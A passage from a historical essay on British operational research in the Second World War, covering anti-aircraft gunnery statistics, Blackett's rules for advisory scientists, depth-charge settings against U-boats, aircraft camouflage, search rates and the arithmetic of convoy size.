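| October 1940 | | 11,000 |
| January 1941 | | 4,000 |

The two September figures differ by a factor of about 17, partly because gunners claimed too many aircraft. Basil Collier, who printed the division's report in the official history of Britain's air defence, compared British claims with German loss records and found that claims in busy periods were nearly always exaggerated, "sometimes grossly". The mix of day and night firing probably explains more of the difference. The heavy guns fired 260,000 rounds in September, which at 30,000 rounds per aircraft would have brought down only about nine. Yet the International Churchill Society credits anti-aircraft fire with about a fifth of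 the 1,630 aircraft brought down in the Battle of Britain, or more than 300 in a few months. These numbers are hard to reconcile unless the estimate of 30,000 leaves out daylight firing. Nobody can check the one-fifth share against German records, which seldom distinguish aircraft lost to guns from other losses.

Over the first fourteen months of the war, the 6th Division's heavy guns fired 298 rounds for each aircraft claimed when the crew could see the target and 2,444 when they could not. The command's average rounds per claim rose nearly eightfold between August and September 1940, mostly because the Germans had turned to bombing by night rather than because of worse gunnery.

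The same caution applies to the later improvement. September was an unusually bad month to start from, because Pile had ordered a barrage that he knew would hit very little, though he said it "bucked people up tremendously". Crews then gained experience and better radar arrived. Spartacus Educational gives these as the reasons for the improvement and does not mention Blackett. Douglas, too, attributed the rapid improvement early in 1941 to the use of radar in night defence. The scientists helped to train the crews and helped them use the radar, so their contribution is hard to separate from these two causes, especially as nobody ran a group of batteries without scientists for comparison.

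Rounds per bird, the number of shells fired for each aircraft destroyed, was also a proxy measure. Douglas wrote in The London Gazette that the value of the guns did not lie mainly in the aircraft they destroyed. The guns turned some bombers back and kept the rest high, which made their bombing less accurate. The extra height also helped the night fighters, whose radar could not detect targets farther away than the fighter's own height above the ground. A battery could have improved its rounds per bird by firing only at easy targets, but this would have weakened the defences.

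### The coastal batteries

Blackett's *Operational Research* (1953) looks back on the problems he studied during the war, and one from this period has become a popular story about statistics. Coastal batteries appeared to need far fewer shells to shoot down each aircraft than inland ones. According to EE World, a trade publication, people suggested that radar worked differently over water, or that inland sets suffered from ground echoes or interference from other signals. Blackett looked into how the numbers were collected. Inland claims could be checked against wreckage, but claims over the sea could not and were accepted anyway, which made the coastal batteries look more efficient.

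Suppose that every crew honestly claims two aircraft for each one it destroys. An inland battery and a coastal battery each fire 8,000 shells, claim two aircraft and destroy one. Searchers find one wreck inland, so the inland battery's record becomes 8,000 rounds per bird. The coastal battery's claims can't be checked against wrecks, so its record is 4,000 and it looks twice as good. The difference between the records comes only from whether claims could be checked. The proposed explanations were all reasonable, and a command that believed one of them might have spent months moving radar sets to copy an advantage that did not exist.

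### The memoranda of 1941 and 1943

When Blackett left for Coastal Command, Pile reportedly complained that it had stolen his "magician". Basil Schonland, a South African physicist, took over the anti-aircraft work in August 1941. The Army later extended the group's work to every kind of land warfare and renamed it the Army Operational Research Group.

By then other headquarters wanted scientists, and Blackett had to explain what they should do there. *Scientists at the Operational Level* (Blackett, 1941) is the written version of a talk he gave to senior Admiralty staff on 16 September. He argued that a scientist who encouraged officers to think in numbers could help them avoid running the war by "gusts of emotion". The talk won him the post of Chief Adviser on Operational Research at the Admiralty from 10 December. In 1943 he added a note on methodology, and he later reprinted both in *Studies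 of War* (Blackett, 1962).

Blackett's rules begin with the scientist's need for all the signals, track charts and combat reports from an operation. A command could not send these secret records to outside laboratories, so the scientists had to work at its headquarters. They also had to spend time with the crews, because combat reports leave out details such as an operator's hands being too cold to turn a wheel properly.

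The head of the section should report directly to the commander-in-chief. If a finding about badly sited guns has to pass through the officers who sited them, it may not reach anyone who can act on it. The section should also be free to choose its own problems. An officer who assumed that the coastal batteries shot better might well have asked Blackett to explain the difference, but was unlikely to ask him to check that it was real. Blackett wanted first-rate research scientists and thought a section that merely produced routine statistics would be of little use.

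The scientists should have no power to give orders. Morse and Kimball's reason was that a decision involves more than numbers. A practical reason is that a scientist who has ordered a new tactic has a stake in its success and is no longer the best person to measure it.

In return, the scientists had to work to the commander's deadlines. A laboratory researcher can work until confident of the answer, but a commander expecting a raid that night will decide with or without advice, so a rough answer that afternoon is better than a good one in a month. Blackett also thought scientists put too much effort into inventing new devices and too little into using existing ones properly. New equipment took years to arrive, and crews would then misuse it for the same reasons they misused the old.

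Much of this reappeared in 1951 in the National Research Council's *Operations Research*, a report by an American committee that included Philip Morse. The committee wrote that operations research stops being operations research if an organisation tucks it away in "some obscure corner of the organization chart". Like Blackett, it wanted groups to have unimpeded access to information, and it said that nobody could list a group's tasks in advance.

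### The variational method

The 1943 note deals with how to predict the effect of a change in tactics. Modelling the whole operation is the obvious method, but it is prone to error. For anti-aircraft fire, it would mean calculating the chance of a hit from the ballistics of the shell, the errors of the radar and predictor, the skill of the crew and the behaviour of the pilot. Many of these are unknown, and mistakes in each multiply.

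Blackett proposed starting from the result that the operation already achieves. Call the result *Y*, for example the number of aircraft destroyed in a month, and suppose it depends on many factors *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on. The scientist does not need the full formula for *Y*. He needs to know how much *Y* changes when one factor changes a little and the others stay the same:

Δ*Y* ≈ (∂*Y*/∂*X*₁) × Δ*X*₁

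The observed value of *Y* already includes the effects of the unknown factors, so analysts do not have to calculate them as long as the change in tactics does not affect them.

In an invented example, a command fires 100,000 shells in a month and destroys 20 aircraft, or 5,000 rounds for each one destroyed. Its batteries keep each bomber under fire for 60 seconds on average. Better warning would let them start 15 seconds earlier, and the commander has to decide whether they should.

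At the same rate of fire, they would use 25 per cent more shells. If the extra shells were as effective as the others, the command would destroy 25 aircraft. But the bomber is farther away in those first 15 seconds. Suppose the records of past engagements, sorted by range, show that shells at that distance are half as effective. The command can then expect to destroy 12.5 per cent more aircraft, or 22.5.

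The estimate does not require knowing why a shell has a 1 in 5,000 chance of destroying an aircraft. It also shows that rounds per bird, the number of shells fired for each aircraft destroyed, can get worse while the command destroys more aircraft. When the total rises from 100,000 shells to 125,000, rounds per bird rises from 5,000 to about 5,600, but the command destroys 2.5 more aircraft, using 10,000 extra shells for each. Whether that is worth it depends on how many shells the factories can make and what each bomber would otherwise have destroyed. The scientist can make the same estimate for other changes, such as moving a radar set or retraining a crew, and tell the commander which gives the most for the effort.

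Checking the prediction afterwards is harder. If the command expects to destroy 20 aircraft a month, chance alone will commonly move the actual number up or down by four or five, which would hide an improvement of 2.5. Even with everything else constant, the command would need more than two years of each tactic to be reasonably sure of the difference. So scientists had to look for much larger effects or measure something they could observe more often than destroyed aircraft, such as how close the shells burst.

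The method also assumes that the enemy carries on as before. German bombers under heavy fire first climbed, then opened out their formations, then scattered, so longer firing might have made the last 60 seconds less effective. The National Research Council's committee made the same point about aircraft searching for ships. The best altitude depends on the conditions, and the scientist has to revise the answer when they change.

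A Naval Submarine League review of Stephen Budiansky's book on Blackett contrasts the strict empiricism of the British groups with Morse's preference for building theory from first principles. Blackett's method suited people with a lot of data and very little time. It was much less useful for a weapon or campaign that did not exist yet, because there was no observed *Y* to start from.

### What the rules assume about the commander

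Blackett's rules gave the scientist only access and a hearing. They work if the commander wants to know what is going wrong, can change it, and has a goal that the scientists accept. Pile met all these conditions. He called the group "invaluable", and most of its recommendations concerned guns and crews under his command. The rules include no remedy for a commander who ignores his scientists, and no guidance for scientists who think the goal itself is wrong.

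Blackett ran into this when his calculations involved more than one command. In February 1943 he gave the Cabinet's Anti-U-boat Warfare Committee a paper on the value of long-range aircraft. According to Military History Now's *Slide Rule Strategy* (2023), his figures implied that one Liberator bomber used against submarines would save about 16 ships over its working life. He calculated the value of each aircraft because long-range aircraft were scarce, and any sent to protect convoys could not bomb Germany.

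Opponents called Blackett's analysis "slide rule strategy", and he complained that Whitehall had "an allergy to arithmetic". The main obstacle was probably the lack of an agreed goal rather than the arithmetic. Everyone in Anti-Aircraft Command agreed that destroying bombers was good, so a scientist could compare two ways of doing it. But there was no common unit for comparing a ship saved in the Atlantic with a factory damaged in Germany, and the people who ran the two campaigns disagreed about which would win the war. The naval and air staffs nevertheless studied his paper and soon renewed the request for more aircraft.

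The National Research Council's committee set similar limits. It thought numbers were most useful for equipment and tactics. It wrote that large strategic problems contain many smaller ones that nobody can express fully in numbers, and that operations research has little to offer on those. After the war, Blackett and some of his colleagues tried with little success to apply their methods to social policy, where people disagreed about the goals as well as the means.

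## Coastal Command: attacking submarines from the air

Coastal Command's operational research section opened in June 1941, three months after Blackett arrived as the commander's scientific adviser. According to the Air Ministry, it never had more than about 25 members, six of whom were or became Fellows of the Royal Society. A crew typically flew 500 hours for each attack on a U-boat, and Timothy Walton, who has written on the section's methods, estimates that each attack took 55,000 man-hours or more, including the work of mechanics and other ground staff. Yet in 1941 only two or three percent of attacks on visible U-boats sank them.

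Conrad Waddington, a biologist who later ran the section, wrote its official history at the end of the war. According to *Derek Law's Bibliography*, security rules delayed its publication until 1973. Later historians rely on it heavily, which means much of the evidence is Waddington's account of his own group's work.

### Why 100 feet looked right

A depth charge is a container of explosive with a trigger, called a pistol, that fires at a chosen water pressure and therefore at a chosen depth. Aircraft dropped several in a line, called a stick. In the first two years of the war, crews usually set them for 100 or 150 feet. Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic* explains the 100-foot setting. On average, the U-boat had been out of sight for about 50 seconds when the aircraft attacked, and it dived at about two feet a second, so it should have been about 100 feet down.

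The physicist E. J. Williams (not the E. C. Williams who had studied radar plotting) studied the records of past attacks. The historian Colin Baxter (not the Baxter who wrote the OSRD's history) gives the sample as 215 attacks up to May 1941. Two of these attacks had sunk a U-boat, another 2.5 per cent had probably done so, and 15 per cent had caused some damage. Williams also found that in about 40 per cent of attacks the boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. An average of 50 seconds was a poor guide because it combined boats still on the surface with boats that had submerged long before.

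Boats on the surface were also much easier to hit, because the aircraft's crew knew where they were. A submerged boat could turn and change speed. *Attacks by Aircraft*, a chapter of an American study of anti-submarine warfare, calculates the area in which a 500-ton U-boat could be after it disappears. The area stays very small for about 15 seconds, then grows to about 270,000 square feet after a minute. An American depth charge exploding at the right depth could sink a boat whose centre lay within a rectangle of 190 by 40 feet, or 7,600 square feet. Six charges with no overlap would therefore cover only a sixth of the area possible after a minute, and the aircraft's crew would still have to guess the depth.

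Williams estimated that a boat that was visible or had just submerged was potentially about ten times as valuable a target as one that had been gone for longer. Of every 100 attacks, 40 were early and 60 were late. If each early attack counts for ten points and each late one for one point, the early attacks account for 400 points out of 460, or 87 per cent of the possible sinkings. The command had set its depth charges for the late attacks, which accounted for the other 13 per cent.

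### The geometry of a shallow explosion

Experiments suggested that the 250-pound depth charge had a lethal radius of only 15 to 20 feet. The hull of a surfaced U-boat is roughly a cylinder 16 feet across, with its centre line about 6.5 feet below the water. If the lethal radius is 20 feet, the charge has to explode within 28 feet of that centre line to be lethal (20 feet plus the hull's 8-foot radius).

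At 100 feet the explosion is more than 90 feet from the centre line, even if the charge is directly under the boat. At 25 feet it is 18.5 feet below the centre line, and by Pythagoras it can also be √(28² − 18.5²) = 21 feet to either side. The same sum for other depths gives:

| Depth of explosion | Shallowest hull centre it can reach | Width of the strip in which it sinks a surfaced boat |
| --- | --- | --- |
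| 100 feet | 72 feet | none |
| 65 feet | 37 feet | none |
| 50 feet | 22 feet | none |
| 25 feet | surface | 42 feet |

Coastal Command's first change was to set its depth charges for 50 feet. The Admiralty's Anti-Submarine Warfare Committee accepted Williams's argument in the summer of 1941. According to Lancaster University's *Choosing the Depth*, the change came at the end of that year, and fuse errors meant that a charge set for 50 feet could explode at around 65. According to the American study, the centre of a boat that had been under for 15 seconds was about 40 feet down, so a charge that exploded at 65 feet could reach only boats that were about to become hard to find.

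The 25-foot setting had to wait for a new pistol, which arrived in July 1942. Blackett later wrote that captured U-boat crews believed Britain had introduced a powerful new explosive, when it had only turned an adjuster from 100 feet to 25. His account omits the year's delay and, as Baxter points out, is wrong about the explosive, because the command had begun to use a new one a few months earlier. The basic idea was not new either. A paper of December 1939 had already reported that many U-boats were near the surface when attacked, and the command's air staff knew that surfaced boats mattered most. Williams added a count of how often boats were at or near the surface when attacked and an estimate of how much the deep setting reduced the effectiveness of attacks.

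### How much did attacks improve?

The published claims differ widely, partly because they count different attacks.

| Source | Claim | Attacks counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Williams's forecast, 1941, in Baxter | Sinkings rise from 1–2 per cent to 10–20 per cent | All |
| HistoryNet | Fivefold improvement at once, on going from 75 feet to 25 | Not specified |
| Lancaster University | 7 per cent sank a boat in the second half of 1942 | All |
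| Baxter | 30 per cent sank a boat in July to October 1943 | Visible boats |
| Air Ministry | From 2–3 per cent in 1941 to about 40 per cent in 1944 | Visible boats |

HistoryNet's version, which credits American scientists, is the least convincing. Air Marshal Sir Philip Joubert, who commanded Coastal Command from June 1941, complained in 1942 that only 6 per cent of attacks were sinking U-boats, when he had expected at least 20 per cent. The rise from 1 to 7 per cent was large, but the change of depth was only one of several changes made that summer.

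American records allow a more direct comparison. In the second half of 1942, US aircraft made 39 attacks with charges set for 50 feet, and 3 per cent of these sank or damaged a U-boat, compared with 11 per cent of all 167 attacks. The comparison is weak, however, because 3 per cent of 39 is only one attack.

The same records show that success depended heavily on whether the boat had submerged. In 43 attacks from July 1942 to July 1943 on boats that had been under for more than 30 seconds, the aircraft damaged none. The share of all attacks that sank or damaged a boat rose from 11 per cent in the second half of 1942 to 25 per cent in the first seven months of 1943. Over the same period, the proportion of attacks made on fully surfaced boats rose from 10 to 35 per cent. If the success rate for each degree of submergence had stayed at its 1942 level, this change alone would have raised the overall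 rate to about 23 per cent. Most of the American improvement in that period therefore came from catching more boats on the surface, where depth charges at the shallow setting could reach them.

The new explosive was Torpex, a mixture of TNT, aluminium powder and the powerful explosive RDX. Estimates of its advantage over the old filling ranged from 35 to 50 per cent. Lancaster University reports that the Admiralty thought the force of an explosion was inversely proportional to distance, while the scientists found that it was closer to inversely proportional to the square of distance. On the scientists' view, 50 per cent more power would extend a lethal radius of 20 feet to 24.5 feet (20 × √1.5), rather than the 30 feet the Admiralty would have expected. Even this was well worth having against a boat whose position and depth were uncertain, because the chance of a hit then grows with the cube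 of the radius and would rise by a factor of about 1.8 (1.225³).

Blackett and Joubert therefore pressed for Torpex, but Bomber Command wanted the RDX for its bombs. Torpex charges began arriving in April 1942, at first only about 260 a month, roughly what Coastal Command used. They came into service at almost the same time as the 25-foot pistol, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Joubert thought the shallower setting had helped at least as much as the explosive.

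Neither can explain why attacks kept improving in 1943, when crews already had both. Aiming and training were better by then. From April, many U-boats also stayed on the surface to fight aircraft with their guns, which made them more dangerous but easier to hit.

### Judging an attack without a wreck

Attacks at sea left no wreck to inspect, and a damaged U-boat that dived looked much like one that sank. Crews filled in a form the section had designed, naval staff questioned them, and the section measured any photographs. American assessors then graded each attack by letter, with A and B meaning sunk or probably sunk, and C and D meaning damaged.

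On 15 September 1942 a Whitley bomber straddled the fully surfaced U-261 with five Torpex charges, then dropped another into the oil and debris five seconds after the submarine's bow went under. The crew reported that they had "more than likely" destroyed it. An investigation confirmed the sinking, but only after the war, more than two and a half years later. For the command's Bay of Biscay patrols in the summer of 1943, the post-war count of submarines destroyed was lower than the estimates made at the time.

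The delay affected decisions. In August 1942 Joubert wrote that he saw very little sign of damage to the enemy and was losing faith in the 250-pound charge. He had heard that one of his aircraft had mistaken a British submarine, HMS *Talisman*, for an enemy and attacked it accurately, and that the submarine had carried on undisturbed. The Admiralty replied that *Talisman* had been 47 feet down, that the charges had fallen across its stern, and that repairs would take at least 14 days. Joubert still wanted a 600-pound bomb. Waddington later called the decision to develop it "almost certainly a mistake". By the end of the war the command had dropped 5,790 Torpex depth charges but only 97 of the 600-pound bombs, which sank one U-boat in 1943.

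The scientists thought the trouble was aim. Crews claimed to drop their charges within about 20 yards of the target, and the air staff believed them. The section could not quickly find out whether a U-boat had sunk, but it could use photographs to measure where the charges fell relative to the boat. The average error was 50 to 60 yards along the aircraft's path and about half that to the side. When the section plotted the photographed sticks of charges together, their centre was about 60 yards ahead of the conning tower, because the command had taught crews to aim ahead of a moving boat and they were aiming too far ahead.

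The photographs were an imperfect sample of attacks. In the summer of 1943 crews photographed about two-thirds of attacks, but the section could measure the results in only a quarter. In attacks along a U-boat's length, the plumes of the explosions often hid the boat, so accurate attacks of this kind were likely to be missing from the sample.

Williams had recommended closer spacing in 1941, but the section changed its advice once it knew the size of the errors. In early 1943 it proposed widening the spacing from 36 feet to 100, predicting that sinkings would rise from 19 to 26 per cent of attacks. The American rectangle of 190 by 40 feet shows why this could work. If an aircraft flies along the length of the boat, six charges 36 feet apart cover 370 feet without a gap (5 × 36 + 190), and six charges 100 feet apart cover 690. If it crosses the boat at right angles, the wide spacing leaves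 gaps of 60 feet, but the strips covered still total 240 feet, against 220 for the narrow spacing. With errors of 150 feet or more, the longer stick was the better choice, and the command adopted it in March 1943.

Practice also mattered. Between May and December 1943, bomb aimers who had dropped more than ten practice bombs in the previous month made good attacks 65 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for those who had dropped fewer.

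### Seeing the submarine first

An aircraft could attack a surfaced boat only if it arrived before the boat dived. The section analysed every sighting up to May 1941 and found that nearly 40 per cent of the U-boats were already diving when the aircrew first saw them. Another 20 per cent were showing only a periscope. So at least 60 per cent of the boats had seen the aircraft first, and the real proportion was higher, because the records did not include boats that dived unseen.

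The section also found that nearly 30 per cent of the boats still visible when attacked were caught in visibility of less than two miles, far more than the frequency of such weather would predict. U-boats were therefore relying on their lookouts to see aircraft, and the scientists concluded that better lookout from the aircraft would produce more sightings but few extra attacks unless the aircraft became harder to see.

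Many of the aircraft had come with the matt black undersides of night bombers, which were meant to defeat searchlights. A U-boat's lookout usually saw an aircraft against a cloudy sky. The aircraft's underside was lit only by light reflected from the sea, about a twentieth as bright as the sky, so even a perfectly white underside would look dark, though no other paint would do better. In spring 1941, before the section existed, one of the command's groups had asked to try light blue, and the scientists encouraged the trials. By the end of the year the aircraft had white undersides and sides.

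At 150 knots an aircraft covers a nautical mile in 24 seconds. If white paint let it get even one mile closer before a lookout noticed it, a boat that would otherwise have been under for 20 seconds when the aircraft arrived would still be on the surface. Walton reports a 20 per cent improvement in detecting boats that had not submerged, but notes that the training of U-boat crews was also getting worse, which may account for some of the improvement.

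Aircrews had to stay alert too. One member of the section toured the stations teaching crews to scan the sea systematically, and devised a binocular support to rest their arms. Early in 1944 the section examined at what point in their watches radar operators made contacts. The operators' efficiency peaked after about a quarter of an hour and was low after about 40 minutes. Psychologists at Cambridge independently found much the same, and both groups recommended watches of no more than half an hour. The command instead changed operators every 45 minutes, which was still better than the previous average of well over an hour.

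### The operational sweep rate

The number of sightings in a month is a poor measure of how well aircraft are searching, because it also rises with the number of hours flown and the number of submarines present. The operational sweep rate removes both effects. If aircraft fly *T* hours over an area *A* that contains *N* submarines on average, and make *C* contacts, the rate is

*Q* = *C* × *A* ÷ (*N* × *T*)

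The result is the area, in square miles, that an aircraft effectively searches per hour, judged by what it found.

The patrol area in the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats crossed on their way to and from French ports, was about 130,000 square miles. Suppose that in one month aircraft fly 2,600 hours, an average of 10 U-boats are in the area, and crews make 60 sightings. The rate is 60 × 130,000 ÷ (10 × 2,600) = 300 square miles an hour. Some months later the command flies 5,200 hours against 20 U-boats and makes 48 sightings. Sightings have fallen by only a fifth, but the rate has fallen by four-fifths, to 48 × 130,000 ÷ (20 × 5,200) = 60 square miles an hour. These counts are invented, but the two rates are close to the real ones for the Bay in the first half of 1942 and that autumn.

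Analysts could also compare the rate with an ideal searcher's. An aircraft flying at 150 knots that sees everything within 10 miles on either side sweeps 2 × 10 × 150 = 3,000 square miles an hour. The actual rate in the Bay was a tenth of this even in good months. American analysts thought that U-boats staying underwater for much of the day might account for a factor of five, and tired lookouts and similar failings for the remaining factor of two.

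*N* was the hardest number to obtain. The Admiralty estimated it from radio bearings on U-boats and the pattern of their voyages. The Air Ministry thought the estimate for the Bay was sometimes accurate to within 20 per cent, but that estimates elsewhere were much less accurate. The American analysts were wary of reading anything into differences smaller than about a factor of three. Analysts could therefore use the rate to find large failures, but it was nearly useless for detecting small improvements.

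In one region off the American coast, aircraft were finding U-boats at a third of the rate in neighbouring regions. Three-quarters of the flying was close to shore, and less than 1 per cent was in the outer zone, where an hour's flying produced ten times as many contacts. Planners had seen that most contacts came from inshore, but that was only because most of the aircraft were there. After they moved some flying outwards, the U-boats there became more cautious, but an hour in the outer zone still produced about three times as many contacts as an hour inshore.

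### The radar war in the Bay

In spring 1942 a few squadrons began to patrol the Bay at night with metre-wave radar and the Leigh Light, a searchlight that lit up the U-boat as the aircraft closed in. U-boats had been recharging their batteries at night but began to do more of it by day, so ordinary daytime patrols also found more of them, and the sweep rate rose for both day and night patrols.

In late summer the rate fell to about a fifth of its earlier value. The Germans had started to fit U-boats with receivers that picked up the metre-wave radar before the aircraft could detect the boat. The receivers could do this because a radar pulse is far stronger when it reaches the U-boat than when its echo returns to the aircraft.

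The section could not identify the cause from the fall in the rate alone. Radar contacts had also been disappearing as aircraft approached. Using radar by day had become a disadvantage, which made sense if the boats could detect its signals. Walton reports that by autumn 1942 the section had worked out from its own analysis and intelligence that U-boats carried the receivers.

Those receivers could not detect 10-cm radar. As more aircraft carried it in early 1943, the sweep rate rose, and by midsummer it was back to its level of a year before. U-boats again had to surface by day. Between May and the first week of August, patrols in and around the Bay sank 28 U-boats and damaged 22, and the share of daytime sightings that led to a sinking rose from 9 per cent to about 20. The scientists had been less successful in predicting the results of night patrols, which never found as many U-boats as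 forecast.

On 5 August the Germans ordered boats to cross submerged by day. Thirty-two crossed that month without loss, and 70 crossed in October with the loss of one. The sweep rate fell again, well before the Germans got receivers for 10-cm waves in the autumn. The drops in the two years therefore had different causes, which could be told apart only with other evidence.

In late 1943 the section found a way to estimate how many vanishing contacts were really U-boats. False contacts, such as those from other aircraft or fish, should depend only on the hours flown. Real ones should also increase with the number of boats on the surface. The section wrote this as

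*K* = *aE* ÷ 1,000 + *b*

Here *K* is contacts per 1,000 hours of flying, *a* the area searched per hour, *E* the number of surfaced U-boats per million square miles, and *b* the false contacts per 1,000 hours. If crews make 25 contacts per 1,000 hours when *E* is 100 and 15 when it is 50, then each 50 boats per million square miles account for ten contacts, and the other five are false. The search rate, *a*, is 200 square miles an hour. The method works only while the enemy's countermeasures stay the same, so the section used data only from periods when it believed they had not changed.

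### Planned flying and planned maintenance

Early in 1942 the section's comparison of radar sets showed that No. 502 Squadron, which flew Whitleys, had much worse equipment than the others. Within six weeks the command withdrew the squadron to refit. The squadron later took part in a trial of how to get more flying out of the aircraft the command already had.

Commanders tended to value serviceability, the share of a squadron's aircraft that are ready to fly. This was a proxy measure, and pursuing it could reduce the flying it was supposed to make possible, because a squadron can keep its serviceability high by leaving aircraft on the ground, where they need little repair. If each hour of flying requires 20 man-hours of maintenance, mechanics who can supply 30,000 man-hours a month can support 1,500 hours of flying. A squadron that flies only 900 hours uses 18,000 man-hours, so most of its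 aircraft stand ready but two-fifths of the mechanics' capacity goes unused.

Cecil Gordon, a biologist in the section, drew up a flying plan for No. 502 Squadron. It sent aircraft on routine patrols whenever the weather allowed and added one sortie per flyable day until there was always an aircraft waiting for mechanics, which meant that the mechanics' capacity, rather than the flying programme, limited the number of sorties. An observer recorded the state of every aircraft each half-hour so that Gordon could calculate how long aircraft spent in repair or waiting for spares. He also tracked the men to see whether any one trade was holding up the others.

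In three of the trial's five months, the squadron flew 61 per cent more hours per aircraft than its previous best, and 79 per cent more than the best average any squadron had achieved over a single period. At one attack per 500 hours, a squadron that had flown 1,000 hours a month would go from two attacks a month to more than three. The Air Ministry credits most of the gain to planning the flying, since the maintenance organisation hardly changed. Scientists were watching the squadron, and no similar squadron flew the old way for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from the attention, though an improvement this large over a previous best is hard to explain by attention alone.

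The section then helped to design a system for setting tasks and staffing in squadrons with any type of aircraft, and this work came to occupy its largest group. This work also changed how the command thought about weather. Studies in 1942 and 1943 found that the command was failing to fly about a quarter of the sorties it wanted, mostly because of bad weather. A squadron on steady patrols could make up much of this loss on good days if it had planned its maintenance for them, but it could not do so in a convoy battle lasting a few days.

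J. J. Vincent, who had worked with Gordon, took similar methods to Transport Command in 1944. Technical officers there welcomed his group's reports, but some senior officers feared that the group was exceeding its advisory role.

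## The Admiralty: how large a convoy should be

After Blackett moved to the Admiralty at the end of 1941, his new group first measured how much escorting warships and aircraft reduced convoy losses. Both helped a great deal, but the Navy could not get many more of either quickly. After heavy losses in the autumn of 1942, the group turned to the way the Navy organised convoys, which the Admiralty could change without waiting for shipyards. The group chose this problem itself. In his review of Stephen Budiansky's *Blackett's War*, McCue quotes Blackett's remark that in most of the important cases the researchers found the vital problems themselves.

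### A rule that contradicted the doctrine

The Admiralty believed that large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. It aimed for about 40 merchant ships and allowed no more than 60. Its rule of thumb for escorts was three warships plus one for every ten merchant ships, or 3 + *N*/10. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website that quotes Blackett at length, nobody seemed to know where the rule had come from.

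Blackett noticed that the escort rule contradicted the belief that small convoys were safer. The rule gave a convoy of 20 ships five escorts and a convoy of 60 ships nine. If the rule was right, the two convoys were equally safe. Three convoys of 20 had 15 escorts in total, so combining them into one convoy of 60 would provide six more escorts than it needed to be as safe as before. Anyone who trusted the rule should therefore have preferred large convoys.

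The group then went through the records of the previous two years. Convoys of fewer than 40 ships had averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5 per cent of them. Larger convoys had averaged 54 ships and lost 1.1 per cent. A small convoy therefore lost about 0.8 ships on average and a large one about 0.6, even though the large convoys averaged 22 more ships.

### Testing the correlation

These figures did not prove that size protected ships, because large and small convoys could have differed in other ways, such as speed. Between August 1942 and January 1943, eastbound convoys sailing at 7 knots lost 4.6 per cent of their ships and those sailing at 9½ knots lost 1.3 per cent, though both averaged about 40 ships. If the large convoys in Blackett's records had included more than their share of fast ones, they would have looked safer even if size made no difference.

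Blackett expected the Admiralty to resist, so the group spent several weeks gathering more evidence, including the accounts of captured U-boat crews. It divided the danger to a merchant ship into separate steps, which can be written as

*L* = *s* × *u* × *p* × *k* ÷ *N*

Here *L* is the fraction of ships lost, *s* the chance that a U-boat sights the convoy, *u* the number of U-boats that then attack, *p* the chance that each gets past the escorts, *k* the number of ships sunk by each U-boat that gets past them, and *N* the number of ships in the convoy. If *s*, *u*, *p* and *k* do not depend on *N*, doubling the size of a convoy halves the fraction lost.

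The group found that U-boats were almost as likely to sight a small convoy as a large one. The US Navy's operations research group later explained why in *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of the American study that also covered air attacks on submarines. U-boats often found ships by their smoke, which was visible much farther away than the ships themselves. If each ship makes smoke a tenth of the time, the chance that no ship in a convoy of 32 is making smoke is 0.9³², or about 3 per cent. In a convoy of 54 it is 0.3 per cent. Smoke therefore makes both convoys visible from the greater distance nearly all the time, so the extra ships add little to the chance of being sighted.

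The Americans were more cautious when they allowed for other means of detection. They assumed that the distance at which U-boats found a convoy grew with the cube root of the number of ships, so U-boats would sight a convoy of 54 about 19 per cent more often than one of 32. A ship in the larger convoy would then face 30 per cent less danger, rather than 41 per cent less if the chance of sighting did not change.

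Once a U-boat was past the escorts, the number of ships it sank also hardly depended on the size of the convoy. A torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards, fired from 2,000 yards to one side of a convoy, can cross about three columns of ships. If the ships are 140 yards long and follow one another at intervals of 800 yards, a torpedo fired at random has a 17.5 per cent chance of hitting a ship in each column and a 44 per cent chance over three columns (1 − 0.825³). Adding more columns does not change that chance, because they are beyond the torpedo's range.

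American figures for U-boat pack attacks on North Atlantic convoys in 1941 and 1942 are consistent with this. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Ships in convoy | Attacks | Average escorts | Average U-boats attacking | Ships sunk per attack | Share of convoy sunk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15–24 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 24% |
| 25–34 | 11 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 19% |
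| 35–44 | 13 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 16% |
| 45–54 | 7 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 4.9 | about 10% |

Larger convoys did not attract larger packs, and they lost no more ships even though they had no more escorts. But the table counts only convoys that packs attacked, so it would not show whether U-boats attacked large convoys more often. The Americans therefore counted losses in all 114 transatlantic convoys that crossed one dangerous region between July 1942 and March 1943. Convoys of 10 to 29 ships lost 0.9 ships on average, while convoys of 30 to 49 and of 50 to 69 both averaged 1.0. A ship in the largest group therefore ran about a third of the risk of a ship in the smallest.

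The rule does not hold for very small convoys, where a U-boat can run out of targets. American submarines sank an average of 0.23 ships for each Japanese ship sailing alone, 0.45 for each convoy of four and about one for each convoy of ten. Each ship was still safer in a convoy, but the gain from adding ships was smaller than in the Atlantic.

### Ships fill the inside, escorts guard the edge

The remaining factor was the chance that a U-boat would get past the escorts. Blackett's group found that this depended only on the number of escorts per mile of perimeter. Large convoys have an advantage because merchant ships fill an area, while escorts guard its perimeter. If the area doubles and the convoy keeps the same proportions, the perimeter grows by only about 41 per cent.

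The real advantage was greater, because escorts did not sail right at the edge. They had to stop U-boats before they came within torpedo range, so they stood some distance off. Suppose each merchant ship takes up 0.2 square nautical miles, roughly what columns 1,000 yards apart and ships 800 yards apart would give, and that escorts keep 3 miles outside the convoy. If the convoy is treated as a circle, the perimeter in miles is

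*P* = 2π × (√(0.2*N*/π) + 3)

The 3 miles stay the same however many ships there are inside. Doubling a convoy from 40 ships to 80 lengthens the perimeter only from 29 miles to 33, or 14 per cent. The formula also shows how the Admiralty's rule spread its escorts:

| Merchant ships | Perimeter (miles) | Escorts under the rule | Escorts per 10 miles | Escorts if 20-ship convoys combine | Escorts per 10 miles |
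| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 26 | 5 | 1.9 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 29 | 7 | 2.4 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 31 | 9 | 2.9 | 15 | 4.8 |

Even with escorts allotted by the rule, a convoy of 60 ships had an escort screen one and a half times as dense as a convoy of 20. If three convoys of 20 combined and kept all their escorts, the screen was two and a half times as dense.

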